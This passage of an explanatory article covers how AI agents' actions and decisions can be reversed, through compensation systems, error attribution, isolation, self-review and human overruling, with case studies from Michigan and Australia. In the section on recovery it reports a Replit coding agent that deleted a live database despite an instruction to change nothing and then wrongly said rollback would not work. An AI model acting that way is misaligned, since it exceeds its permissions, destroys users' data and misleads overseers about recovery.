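2. The system turns the itinerary into five bookings: the flight to Berlin, the Berlin hotel, the train to Cologne, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. It pairs each booking with a cancellation, and records in a dependency graph which bookings rely on which others.
3. Specialised agents make the bookings in order. The system stores the reference numbers, prices and cancellation policies, along with the agents' reasons.
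4. Validation agents check the results. Some checks concern one agent's work, such as whether the hotel covers every night. Others compare the work of several agents, such as whether the train fits the flight times.
5. If a booking fails, or a result fails an important check, the system uses the dependency graph to decide which bookings to cancel. It cancels them in reverse order and replans that part of the trip. It corrects minor problems, such as a missing detail, without cancelling anything.

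SagaLLM can therefore undo a booking that went through without an error message, such as a hotel booking that put the trip over budget. But the validation agents can only compare a booking with the information they have. If the system recorded the wrong travel dates at the start, every booking could pass their checks.

In SagaLLM, Chang and Geng use separate validation agents because language models lose track of earlier information. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to plan a Thanksgiving dinner and keep someone at home while the turkey was in the oven. When a guest's flight was delayed, the new plan sent the cook out and left the oven unattended. In another test, DeepSeek R1 responded to a traffic jam at 1:00 by sending a driver to the airport, although he had already arrived at 12:40 under the original schedule. SagaLLM keeps a record of actions outside the model because an agent can't reliably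 undo actions it has lost track of.

These models are now old, and Chang and Geng describe individual plans without giving success rates. The tests also involved only schedules, so compensation meant cancelling entries in a plan, which is easier than getting a hotel to cancel a room.

### Working from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent work as usual and requires no advance planning. RAC records every use of a tool, meaning any outside program the agent can call, and steps in only when something fails. For example, if a customer wants to change a trip, RAC records each step as the agent changes the flight, changes the hotel and charges a fee.

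1. RAC adds an entry to its log before each tool runs, and marks the entry as completed or failed afterwards.
2. The flight change succeeds, but the hotel's system returns an error. If the fault looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If the hotel change still fails, RAC asks a language model for another tool that could do the job, and tries that.
4. If this fails too, RAC goes through the log and undoes the completed steps in reverse order. Here it changes the flight back.
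5. RAC tells the agent what has happened, so that the agent knows not to charge the fee.

To undo a step, RAC needs a compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and the right inputs, such as the booking reference. Developers can name the compensating tool in the agent's settings or in the tool's own description under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If they do neither, RAC asks a language model to choose. This AI decision can also be wrong, and a mistake could add a second harmful action to the first.

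A reported error or a timeout usually triggers RAC. Developers can also write prompts that ask a model to look for wrong results, but they have to supply the test. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, published by WSO2, where most of RAC's authors work, concedes that RAC does not itself solve the problem of wrong answers that raise no error. A bank could use RAC to lift a freeze it already knew was wrong, but not to find out which freezes to suspect.

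Other systems decide whether to reverse an action based on a measured result. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of executed actions, and the system keeps or reverts them based on a severity score. This can catch a harmful action that returned no error, provided the harm affects the score. A wrongly frozen account, for example, might not affect any score until the customer complained.

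If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that it would otherwise raise an error over harmless tools, such as a print command, which can't be undone. But a sent email can't be undone either, so RAC would skip it, and the rollback would look complete even though a customer had received a false confirmation. Perera and colleagues leave a better solution to future work, such as letting the user decide. In the meantime, a developer could list the tools known to be harmless and have RAC report any other step it couldn't undo.

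RAC also undoes every completed step, including those that were fine, and doesn't account for the cost. WSO2 gives the example of cancelling a flight, which usually incurs a fee. An operator therefore has to decide whether a reversal is worth its cost before starting one.

### How the two systems compare

Perera and colleagues tested RAC against SagaLLM and an ordinary agent that chooses one action at a time. They also tested the ordinary agent with added instructions on how to recover from failures. They ran each problem three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash unless stated otherwise.

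The researchers who tested SagaLLM found that the published code failed when they ran it, and its developers did not reply to their message. The researchers added a missing part of the procedure, rewrote prompts and fixed errors in the code that SagaLLM generated. The version they tested was therefore partly their own work, and the original developers might have got better results with their own version.

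The first test was τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. An agent succeeds if it completes the customer's request, or if it declines and leaves no side effects.

| Success rate | Airline | Shop | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 82% | 90% | 45% |
| SagaLLM | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| RAC | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The recovery instructions made almost no difference to the ordinary agent in the airline and shop tests. In the telecoms test, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM completed only 2%. The two still look equally good because SagaLLM got nearly all of its successes by declining. RAC used more tokens per task, 176,000 against 100,000.

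The second test used five planning problems from REALM-Bench, including the dinner and a wedding. Every system succeeded in nearly all runs, although the paper gives RAC three successes out of three on the basic dinner problem in one table and one out of three in another.

The systems differed mainly in how much they undid. SagaLLM recorded 137 compensations on the basic dinner problem. When a guest's flight was delayed, SagaLLM recorded 33 and RAC recorded none. Perera and colleagues found that SagaLLM's validation agent sometimes rejected the initial plan, which started another round of planning and cancelling even though no action had failed. A validation agent that can detect mistakes without an error message can also raise false alarms, and in SagaLLM each false alarm can trigger reversals.

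For the third test, Perera and colleagues wrote three problems with failures that the agent's instructions didn't mention. In the first, machines break down temporarily and the agent only has to try again. In the second, they break down for good, and the agent has to stop without leaving anything half done. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. Perera and colleagues later ran these problems again with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

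| Successful runs out of 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 3 | 6 |
| SagaLLM | 4 | 1 |
| RAC | 8 | 6 |

RAC's lead over SagaLLM with Gemini could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.13 for 8 out of 9 runs against 4 out of 9, even when the three runs of each problem are treated as independent. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent with recovery instructions did as well as RAC, and no system solved the group booking. A better model may therefore reduce the need for RAC, but nine runs are too few to tell.

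Perera and colleagues also let SagaLLM attempt the permanent breakdown without its usual limits on tokens and planning rounds. It replanned ten times, used five million tokens and ran about 34,000 needless compensations before it stopped. At a cancellation fee of $50 each, those compensations would cost $1.7 million. RAC with Gemini also ran more compensations than necessary on the group booking. It recorded 15 where two cancellations should have been enough, perhaps because the agent booked again after each rollback. An operator should limit how many compensations a system can run for one task without a person's approval.

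### Finding the wrong step

RAC undoes every step, so it works without identifying which one was wrong. To undo less, an operator has to find the mistake. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for the decisive error in a failed run, which is the earliest mistake from which the agents can't recover. The method uses conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from labelled cases, to find a set of consecutive steps likely to contain that error.

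In one version of the method, a language model gives each step a suspicion score. The program then adds up the scores from the last step backwards, divides the sum by the number of steps, and includes as many steps as it can without exceeding a threshold.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sum from this step to the end, divided by 5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

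The suspect series is steps 3 to 5. The system goes back to its state at step 3 and restarts with a description of the failed attempt, so that it can avoid the same mistake.

The program sets the threshold using past failures in which the decisive error is known. For each of 99 such failures, it calculates the sum from the decisive error to the end, and it takes the 80th lowest sum as the threshold. For a new failure from the same source, the series has an 80% chance of containing the error. As with the bank's freezes, the 80% chance holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores make the series longer.

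Another version lists suspect steps from the start of the run, so it always includes step 1. It did best on Who&When, a collection of 184 real failed runs in which people had marked the decisive error, usually an early one. At the 80% level it ruled out about 31% of the steps. This could save time for a person reading the log, but a system that rolls back to the first suspect step would still have to restart the whole run.

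Feng and colleagues tested rollbacks on school mathematics problems, using 100 failed runs from each of three sets that differed in where most errors occurred. They compared returning to the start of the suspect series of steps with returning to the single most suspicious step.

| Where most errors occurred | Solved after going back to the most suspicious step | Solved after going back to the start of the series |
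|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 77% |
| Middle | 67% | 68% |
| Late | 71% | 75% |

The differences are within one standard deviation, so the test doesn't show that the series leads to more successful recoveries. The simpler method also went back far enough slightly more often when errors were in the middle (86% against 81%) or late (86% against 82%). But it doesn't guarantee this on other runs, whereas the user of the new method can choose the 80% level in advance.

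The guarantee applies to runs known to have failed. If a bank only suspects a group of runs, and a quarter of them contain a decisive error, a series with an 80% guarantee will include that error in about 20% of the runs (0.25 × 0.8). The method also assumes a single decisive error per run.

Going back is easy in mathematics because the agents have changed nothing outside their conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world, which may be only partly reversible. If step 3 was a payment, deleting it from the agent's context leaves the money in the other account. The agent might then pay again because its context no longer includes the first payment.

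### What else has to be undone

After finding the wrong step, the operator has to decide which later steps to undo with it. In SagaLLM's five-booking trip, suppose the system bases the dates of the Berlin hotel and the train on the first flight, the dates of the Cologne hotel on the train, and the date of the flight home on the Cologne hotel.

| Wrong booking | Bookings that relied on it | Total to undo |
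|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight to Berlin | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 2. Berlin hotel | None | 1 |
| 3. Train to Cologne | 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 4. Cologne hotel | 5 | 2 |
| 5. Flight home | None | 1 |

If each cancellation costs $50 and the Berlin hotel is wrong, following the dependencies costs $50. Going back to step 2 and undoing everything after it costs $200, and undoing all five bookings, as RAC would, costs $250.

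Dependencies also affect the value of a check. If there is a 60% chance that the Berlin hotel is the wrong booking and a 40% chance that it is the train, cancelling everything that might be affected costs $200. A $5 check that shows which one is wrong brings the expected cost down to

$5 + 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $150 = $95.

A booking based on a mistake doesn't always need to be cancelled. If the train was a day late, the Cologne hotel may be able to move the reservation by a night. The graph shows which bookings to review, but someone still has to decide what to do with each one.

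Korth and colleagues wanted compensation to leave the effects of dependent transactions intact. That works well when the original action was legitimate and someone no longer wants it. A shopper who cancels an order doesn't make the next shopper's order wrong. But if an AI system wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster and another program then refuses them a loan because of it, removing the mark leaves the refusal in place.

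Research on databases that have been attacked deals with this second situation. Luenam and Liu describe a repair tool based on a method by Ammann, Jajodia and Liu. After an intrusion detector reports the malicious transactions, the tool finds the harmless transactions that used data from them, then those that used data from the affected transactions, and so on. It repairs the damage while the database stays in use. Restoring an old backup would also remove the damage, but it would discard all the good work done since the backup was made.

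Undoing every transaction that depends on a bad one can still discard too much. Suppose an attacker changes a balance from $500 to $900, and the customer then deposits $100, which brings it to $1,000. The deposit relied on the false balance, so a program that undid every affected transaction and stopped there would leave $500 instead of the correct $600. *Rewriting histories* (2000) presents a method that reorders the record of past transactions so that the unaffected good ones come first, then looks for others to save among the rest. It saves more good transactions than methods based only on a dependency graph.

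Dependencies are harder to trace in an AI agent than in a database. A database can record which data each transaction read, but a language model takes in its whole context at once, and any part may influence a later decision. If an agent mistakes a customer for a Gold member, its log may not show which later decisions the mistake affected. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) proposes software that tracks where results come from as they pass through an agent's task. The software can show that the agent received a false result before it acted, but not whether the result changed what it did.

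### Isolating suspicious actions

The repair methods begin with transactions that a detector has reported as malicious. While a user is only suspected, damage can spread during the investigation. Database researchers therefore proposed isolation, in which the suspected user keeps working in a separate version of the data that nobody else sees. If the user turns out to be innocent, the system merges their changes into the main version. Otherwise, it discards them, and no other transaction needs repair.

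Isolation is useful when it is unclear whether a user has done something wrong, because it delays the decision with less harm than either blocking or trusting the user. Unlike holding an action, it also lets the user or an AI agent build further work on the isolated changes.

It still delays the correct changes. Let e be the harm to others from relying on a wrong change during the investigation, and d the harm from delaying a right one. If isolation itself costs nothing, it is worthwhile when qe > (1 − q)d, or

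q > d/(d + e).

Suppose an AI agent updates the bank details a company uses to pay its suppliers. If a wrong change would send $2,000 to a thief and a two-day delay costs an honest supplier $20, the company should isolate any change whose probability of being wrong, q, is above about 1%. For postal addresses, the two harms may be similar because a letter goes to the wrong address either way. In that case, isolation makes sense only when q is above 50%.

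Merging can also cause conflicts. If a supplier corrects its own details while the agent's version is in isolation, the system has two new versions and someone has to choose between them.

Some recent agent systems check an agent's work before releasing its effects. Dong's software holds back an agent's outside effects until it has checked the whole sequence of actions, so it can stop steps that each looked acceptable but are harmful together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) likewise passes on the effects of each stage of an agent's work only after validation. Both depend on the quality of the check, because a wrong change that passes it spreads as it would have if its effects had not been held back.

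### Actions that cannot be undone

Isolation can't help once an effect has left the system. *Revisable by Design* classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. By that definition, demolishing a house is irreversible even though a builder could put up another one. *POLAR* replaces fixed classes with a graded score, available before the system acts, that reflects how hard the action would be to undo and what else it would affect.

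WSO2 recommends handling small irreversible harms as if they could be compensated, for example by giving the customer credit. If the harm would be large, it recommends not letting an agent take the action, or at least requiring a person to approve it first.

Another option is to decide in advance who will pay for a mistake. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, under which a signed agreement sets the terms of each job an agent does. The standard treats the agent's fee separately from any money the agent handles for the user.

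Suppose a user pays an agent $20 to spend $1,000 on supplies. A third party holds the $20 in escrow until the agent has met the agreed conditions. Escrow can't protect the $1,000 in the same way, because the agent has to spend it to do the job. An underwriter, who acts as an insurer, can assess the risk before the $1,000 is released, and may require collateral and further approvals. A user who doesn't want this protection has to decline it explicitly.

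If 2% of such purchases lose the whole $1,000, the underwriter has to charge at least $20 per job to cover its losses. If the true rate is 5%, it loses an average of $30 per job at that price. The underwriter also needs reserves for bad periods, since many agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake in the same week. In a simplified simulation, *Quantifying Trust* found that underwriting could substantially reduce users' losses, but with trade-offs between that protection, the underwriter's solvency and inconvenience to merchants. The simulation doesn't measure how often real agents fail, which the paper leaves to future work.

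Insurance compensates for a financial loss but doesn't undo the action, so it works well for $1,000 of missing supplies but badly for a disclosed diagnosis. Disputed cases still need evidence, because someone has to decide whether the agent was at fault before the underwriter pays.

### When an agent is wrong about recovery

An operator can also fail to reverse an action because they wrongly believe it is irreversible. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025).

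Accounts of the recovery differ slightly. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and performed the rollback. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature, which covers database changes but refers to the "development environment", where programmers try things out. The agent had deleted data from the live production database, so a reader might also have been unsure whether a rollback would work.

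The agent may have invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, its claim was a prediction about h, the share of the remaining harm that a reversal can remove. Anyone who believed the claim would have set h to zero and seen no point in a reversal, however obvious the mistake was. The opposite error is just as dangerous, because an agent that wrongly predicts it can undo a deletion may be more likely to carry one out.

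Before giving an agent access, an operator should delete some test data and try to restore it, to find out what can be recovered. During an incident, the operator should check the backups and logs itself instead of relying on the agent that caused the damage. According to Fortune, Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and building a mode that lets the agent plan changes without touching live code.

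## When correct decisions are undone

A bank that reviews its AI system's account freezes will correct some mistakes but also lift some freezes that were right. These mistaken reversals are easy to miss because a fraudster who gets an account back has no reason to complain.

### Models reviewing their own answers

The easiest way to review a model's decision is to ask the same model whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using models that are now old. Each model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and then answered again, without any new information.

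Two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems from 75.9% to 74.7%, a net loss of about 16 right answers. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. On 1,221 multiple-choice common-sense questions, a single round cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, a net loss of about 460 right answers. GPT-4 kept more of its answers, but its number of right answers on a sample of 200 mathematics problems still fell from 191 to 178.

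In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that eating two yogurts a day for 30 days would cost $75 if four yogurts cost $5. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake it hadn't made and ended up with a wrong answer.

Review did help when the researchers used the correct answers to stop a model from revising anything it had already got right, and GPT-3.5's mathematics score rose to 84.3%. The model could fix some of its errors but couldn't identify which answers needed fixing.

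A later paper, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), tested 29 models with public weights and counted how often self-review made right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Self-review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on reasoning about causes. Four of the results show how much the effect depends on a model's accuracy before self-review.

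| Model and test | Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of right answers spoiled | Share of wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17% | 44 | 381 | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 80% | 44 | 130 | 4.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89% | 159 | 122 | 5.4% | 35.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, mathematics | 92% | 31 | 27 | 2.5% | 27.3% |

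Llama-3.1-70B was over six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with about eight times as many right answers as wrong ones.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to self-review. Across the pooled results of five models, review improved performance on every test. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1 fixed its answers to 14.5% of these puzzles and spoiled its answers to 0.4%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, where checking is harder, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%.

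An overall gain can also hide many mistaken reversals. On a set of expert-level exam questions, Haiku's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, which is not a significant improvement, but it abandoned 77% of the answers it had originally got right. An operator can therefore trust self-review more for questions like whether a return met a 30-day deadline than for judging whether a deposit looks like fraud.

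Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that on a mathematics test, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8%. The paper suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are "deeper". But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference could be due to chance.

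Pressing a model to change its answer makes matters worse. Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions for the same reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch spoiled more additional answers than they fixed. Huang and colleagues cite research in which misleading feedback easily swayed a model. A customer who insists that a freeze is wrong might talk a model out of a correct decision, although Zhang's fixed instructions are only a rough guide to how models respond to a person with something to gain.

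Many reversals of correct decisions begin when the reviewer sees a fault that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed their own answers to materials science questions, making 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct.

### Nine mistakes for six corrections

Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions and 90 are right. A reviewer overturns 10% of the right decisions and 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 9 mistaken reversals and 6 corrections. The number of right decisions falls from 90 to 87, even though the reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

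The rule that Vasudev and colleagues used for interventions in an agent's work applies here too. If a reviewer overturns a share m of right decisions and corrects a share c of wrong ones, reviewing every decision increases the number of right ones when

q > m/(m + c).

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) similarly treats accuracy after self-review as a weighted sum of how often a model keeps right answers and how often it fixes wrong ones. For the reviewer in the example, the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

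| Wrong decisions per 100 | Mistaken reversals | Corrections | Right decisions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 3 | 95 → 88.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 90 → 87 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 15 | 75 → 82.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 30 | 50 → 75 |

The same reviewer can therefore do harm when reviewing every freeze but help when reviewing only the freezes a detector has flagged, 25% of which are wrong.

Small differences in m matter a lot when most decisions are right. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. One method, in which the model asks itself questions to verify its answer, fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. Another, in which the model looks for outside evidence, fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If those rates held for 100 decisions, 90 of them right, the first method would spoil about 6.8 and fix about 4.1. The second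 would spoil about 4.1 and fix about 4.7, a small net gain.

Zhang also tried using a program to decide, from a model's first answer, whether to review it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, reviewing everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but reviewing selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, selective review left accuracy at 56.1%, while reviewing everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the saved records don't establish that every such program was tested only on examples it hadn't learned from. An operator should compare any selective scheme with both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

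### When people overrule an AI system

People also overturn correct decisions, some kinds more often than others. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each participant read ten accounts, half of them lies, and saw a verdict on each from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the detector and set its accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

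Participants gave their own verdict on the same 100-point scale as the detector. They moved the score an average of 19 points towards truth when the detector classified an account as a lie, but only 5 points towards a lie when it classified an account as true. They departed furthest from the detector's most confident lie classifications. Part of that effect could come from the scale, since anyone who stays near the middle will be far from an extreme score. But the size of participants' changes didn't vary significantly with confidence when the detector classified an account as true, so the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

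The 89% detector's scores alone separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.90, but these changes lowered it to 0.76 in participants' final scores. With the 54% detector, participants raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.57, which was not a significant improvement. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a program detected lies with 69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

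The researchers found that participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart further from its judgments. They also suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. A bank employee asked to uphold a finding of fraud may feel the same reluctance. Trained investigators with access to account records could well do better than members of the public reading short texts, but the bank would need to test this.

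Reviewers can also abandon their own correct judgements. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people in Japan each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They recorded an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and answered again. Every model was right 70% of the time. The results below are from the groups that saw three models.

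| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer, panel unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer, panel split | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer when the majority of a split panel was wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Change in confidence, panel unanimous | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
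| Change in confidence, panel split | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Participants' confidence changed modestly on a scale from 0 to 6, but the effect on their answers was much larger. In the income task, people who were right gave up their answer about four times in five when all three models were wrong. They were much more likely to keep it when one model disagreed with the other two.

Participants still benefited overall from changing their minds. They were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice, so taking advice from more accurate models usually helped. Advice from three models led to higher accuracy than advice from one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but the difference wasn't significant in the reoffending task. Using five models brought no further significant gain, and when they split 3–2, their advice didn't make people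 more accurate than they were in their first answers. Giving the models faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people switched answers.

### What a mistaken reversal does

If a bank lifts a correct freeze, the fraudster can empty the account within minutes. Freezing it again restores the correct status but doesn't bring the money back. The loss falls on whoever the money was stolen from, or on the bank if it has to compensate them.

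People may have relied on the first decision. Suppose an AI agent correctly cancels a hotel booking at the customer's request, and the customer books a room elsewhere. If a reviewer wrongly decides that the customer never asked for the cancellation and restores the booking, the customer now has two rooms to pay for.

A decision can also be reversed repeatedly. If the reviewer in the earlier example kept reviewing the same 100 accounts and ignored previous rulings, the number of right outcomes would fall from 90 to 87 and then settle at about 86. Roughly 17 accounts would change status in every round without improving the total. Software can repeat these reversals much faster than people can, as SagaLLM did when it ran thousands of needless compensations.

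The harm can spread to future decisions if the bank trains its next model on its reviewers' rulings. The 9 mistaken reversals go into the training data as fraud cases labeled "innocent", and they outnumber the 6 correct reversals. The 4 wrong freezes that the reviewer missed go in as correct. The new model may then fail to freeze similar fraudsters' accounts, so reviewers would never see those cases.

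### Safeguards

The bank can require new evidence before reversing a freeze. A payslip would count, and so would a specific error in the existing file, such as a misread date or a misapplied rule. A reviewer's impression that the freeze looks harsh would not count, nor would a different answer from the same model when asked again. Naming the error lets a second person check it, which helps protect against imaginary faults.

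The experiments support this rule only indirectly. Huang and colleagues recommend outside feedback where available, such as a program's test results. In *MatSciBench*, four of the five models did better when they could write and run code, and four did worse when they reviewed their own work. The models used the code to solve the problems rather than to review finished answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence on reversals.

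A second safeguard is to have an independent reviewer confirm each reversal. If two people each overturn 10% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, both will overturn only 1% of the right decisions and 36% of the wrong ones. In the example, requiring both to agree leaves 0.9 mistaken reversals and 3.6 corrections, so the number of right decisions rises to 92.7 instead of falling to 87. The second person reviews only the 15 cases the first would overturn. However, 2.4 more wrong decisions stay in place than with one reviewer, and the benefit shrinks if both people work from the same misleading file.

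The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first concluded. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment committed to an answer before seeing the models' advice, and many still changed it to follow that advice. The bank should therefore base its decision on the rulings each reviewer made alone, and require a reason for any later change of mind.

A limit on repeated reviews stops people from asking until they get the answer they want. If each request gives a fraudster a 10% chance of success, five requests give a 41% chance. After two requests, the fraudster has a 19% chance, while an honest customer with a 60% chance each time has an 84% chance. Two reviews without new evidence could therefore be a reasonable limit. These figures assume that each review is independent, but a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. New evidence should reopen the case however many reviews there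 have been.

Finally, the bank should keep a record that lets it restore a freeze without starting a new investigation if lifting it turns out to be a mistake. Before lifting the freeze, the system can save its terms, the reasons for it and the names of everyone the bank has notified. The record should also distinguish freezes the bank merely lifted from those it has confirmed were wrong, so that only the confirmed cases become training examples of mistakes.

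### The danger of setting the bar too high

All of these safeguards favour the original decision, which may be wrong. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B reviewed its answers to mathematics problems by choosing "keep" or "change", and the software treated unclear rulings as "keep". The review spoiled none of the 533 right answers, so an operator that counted only mistaken reversals would consider the result perfect, but the review also fixed none of the 786 wrong answers.

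Demanding new evidence is also hardest on people with little paperwork. A customer who earns cash from casual work may have no payslip to show that the money was earned honestly. The bank froze the account because a model flagged it as suspicious, so it is unfair to demand much stronger evidence than that before lifting the freeze.

The standard for reversing a decision should depend on the relative costs of leaving a wrong decision in place and reversing a correct one. With the bank's earlier figures, each correction saves $190 (the $200 of harm less the $10 cost of reversal), and each mistaken reversal costs $100 (the same $10 plus $90 of further fraud). The reviewer's 6 corrections therefore save $1,140, and the 9 mistaken reversals cost $900. Reviewing all 100 decisions is worthwhile if it costs less than $240, even though it leaves fewer decisions right. If the further fraud cost $500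 instead of $90, the 9 mistaken reversals would cost $4,590, and the bank would need a much stricter standard.

By the same reasoning, a bank could remove a "suspicious" mark that has little effect as soon as a customer raises a plausible doubt, but insist on confirmed evidence before releasing $50,000. When a customer can't produce the evidence, the bank should look for it, for example by contacting the sender of the deposit. A missing payslip is weak evidence of fraud if an honest customer might not have one.

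## Reversing a whole class of decisions

An audit can show that a system was often wrong without showing which decisions were wrong. Suppose a bank estimates from a sample that 93% of the accounts it froze under one faulty rule belonged to honest customers. It still can't tell which of the unaudited accounts belong to dishonest ones, so it has to unfreeze them all, leave them all frozen or review them one at a time.

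### The cost rule for a class

With the bank's earlier figures, B + W is $100. Checking each freeze before lifting it therefore pays only if a check costs less than 0.07 × $100 = $7.

| Plan for 1,000 such freezes | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave every freeze | $186,000 |
| Check each one for $20, lift the wrong ones | $29,300 |
| Lift every freeze | $16,300 |
| Check each one for $5, lift the wrong ones | $14,300 |

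The $5 check saves $2 per freeze, but only if it is instant. If a wrong freeze does $20 of harm a day, as before, a one-day delay costs an average of 0.93 × $20 = $18.60 per account. That is more than even a free check would save, so the bank should lift all the freezes immediately.

If lifting a correct freeze led to $1,000 of further fraud instead of $90, a check would be worth up to about $71, which could justify a short delay. The calculation assumes that the 93% applies to the whole class. That figure comes from a real review in Michigan, where it proved too high for the remaining cases.

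### Fixed rules and machine learning

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have each had to correct at least tens of thousands of decisions made by public bodies. Only the Dutch case involved machine learning, and only in part.

Michigan's MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) was built to detect fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits, and Australia's Robodebt to find people who had received too much social security. Both applied fixed rules and could go wrong by averaging income. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Robodebt divided the year's income by 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each, and treated the person as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. The same problem arose in Michigan when MiDAS averaged quarterly wages.

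The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score some benefit applications for risk, but officials made the decisions. Many parents also came under suspicion in other ways. *Minder beloven, meer doen* (Van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025), a review the Dutch government commissioned of its redress programme, describes a fraud investigation into a childminding agency that led officials to stop or reclaim parents' benefits. The three cases are therefore good evidence of what it takes to correct decisions on this scale, though not of how AI models go wrong.

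### Michigan's fraud findings

In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. According to the Associated Press (2017), a first review covered 22,427 of the system's automatic findings and overturned 20,965, or 93%. The state later extended the review to all unappealed findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, and the last column of the table below applies the bank's costs to them.

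| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Most a check would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | $15 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | $56 |

If the first 22,427 cases all belonged to the computer-only group, the state reversed only about 74% of the remaining cases in that group. A check on those cases would have been worth up to $26 rather than $7. The early 93% reversal rate could not replace a random sample of the whole class.

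In the second row, 44% of the findings were wrong even though investigators had looked at the cases. With the bank's costs, reversing every finding is cheaper than leaving them all in place when more than 34% are wrong, so it would have been cheaper here too.

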